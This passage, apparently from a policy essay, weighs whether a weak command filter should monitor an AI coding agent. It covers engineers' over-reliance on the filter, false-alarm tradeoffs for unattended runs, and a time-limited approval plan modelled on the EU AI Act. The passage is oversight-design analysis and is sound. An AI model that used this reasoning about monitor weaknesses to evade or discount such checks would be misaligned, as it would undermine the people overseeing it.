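In the coding example, engineers catch 90% of dangerous commands without the filter (g = 0.9), and the filter catches 30% (h = 0.3). The filter's benefit would disappear if the engineers' catch rate fell by just over four percentage points, to 85.7%. If the filter caught 80% of dangerous commands, the engineers' rate could fall to 50% before accidents increased. Weak monitors therefore need the most care to prevent over-reliance, although people usually justify introducing them as "better than nothing".

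The argument for using the filter is much stronger when there is no other safeguard. If the agent runs overnight with nobody watching, any dangerous command the filter stops is a gain, and false alarms are the main drawback. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the agent would stop about once every 50 commands and get little done. A stricter threshold might catch only 15% of dangerous commands but stop the agent just once every 2,000 commands. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much losing a night's work matters compared with the damage a bad command could do.

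After the Nuneaton accident, the railway added AWS magnets at temporary speed restrictions. This was a reasonable second use, but the magnets are still standard equipment about fifty years later. The best argument for approving such a use only temporarily is that an imperfect monitor can make a better one seem less urgent.

### What temporary approval requires

The EU's AI Act offers a partial model. It has a procedure for testing high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, which requires a plan covering the test's aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring. CERRE finds no equivalent for AI systems that aren't high-risk, so the company with the coding agent would have to write its own plan. The Act defines such testing as temporary and "for its intended purpose", so a company that wants to test a new use, even an informal one, has to state it as a purpose first.

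For the coding agent, approval might cover one team for three months, using a separate copy of the filter with a stricter threshold. In the first month, the filter would record alarms without showing them to anyone or pausing the agent. This would reveal the false-alarm rate without disrupting work, but it would not show how engineers respond to alarms. In the next two months, engineers would receive the alarms while continuing to approve every batch of commands. They would record each alarm, their response and any dangerous command the filter missed.

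Approval should end automatically after three months unless the results justify an extension, because a busy organisation will otherwise tend to leave the filter running. If nobody has analysed the results by then, the company should switch off the agent's copy and use the filter only for chats. Someone other than the engineer who proposed the filter should decide whether to grant the extension. The plan should also state who will build or buy a better monitor, and by when.
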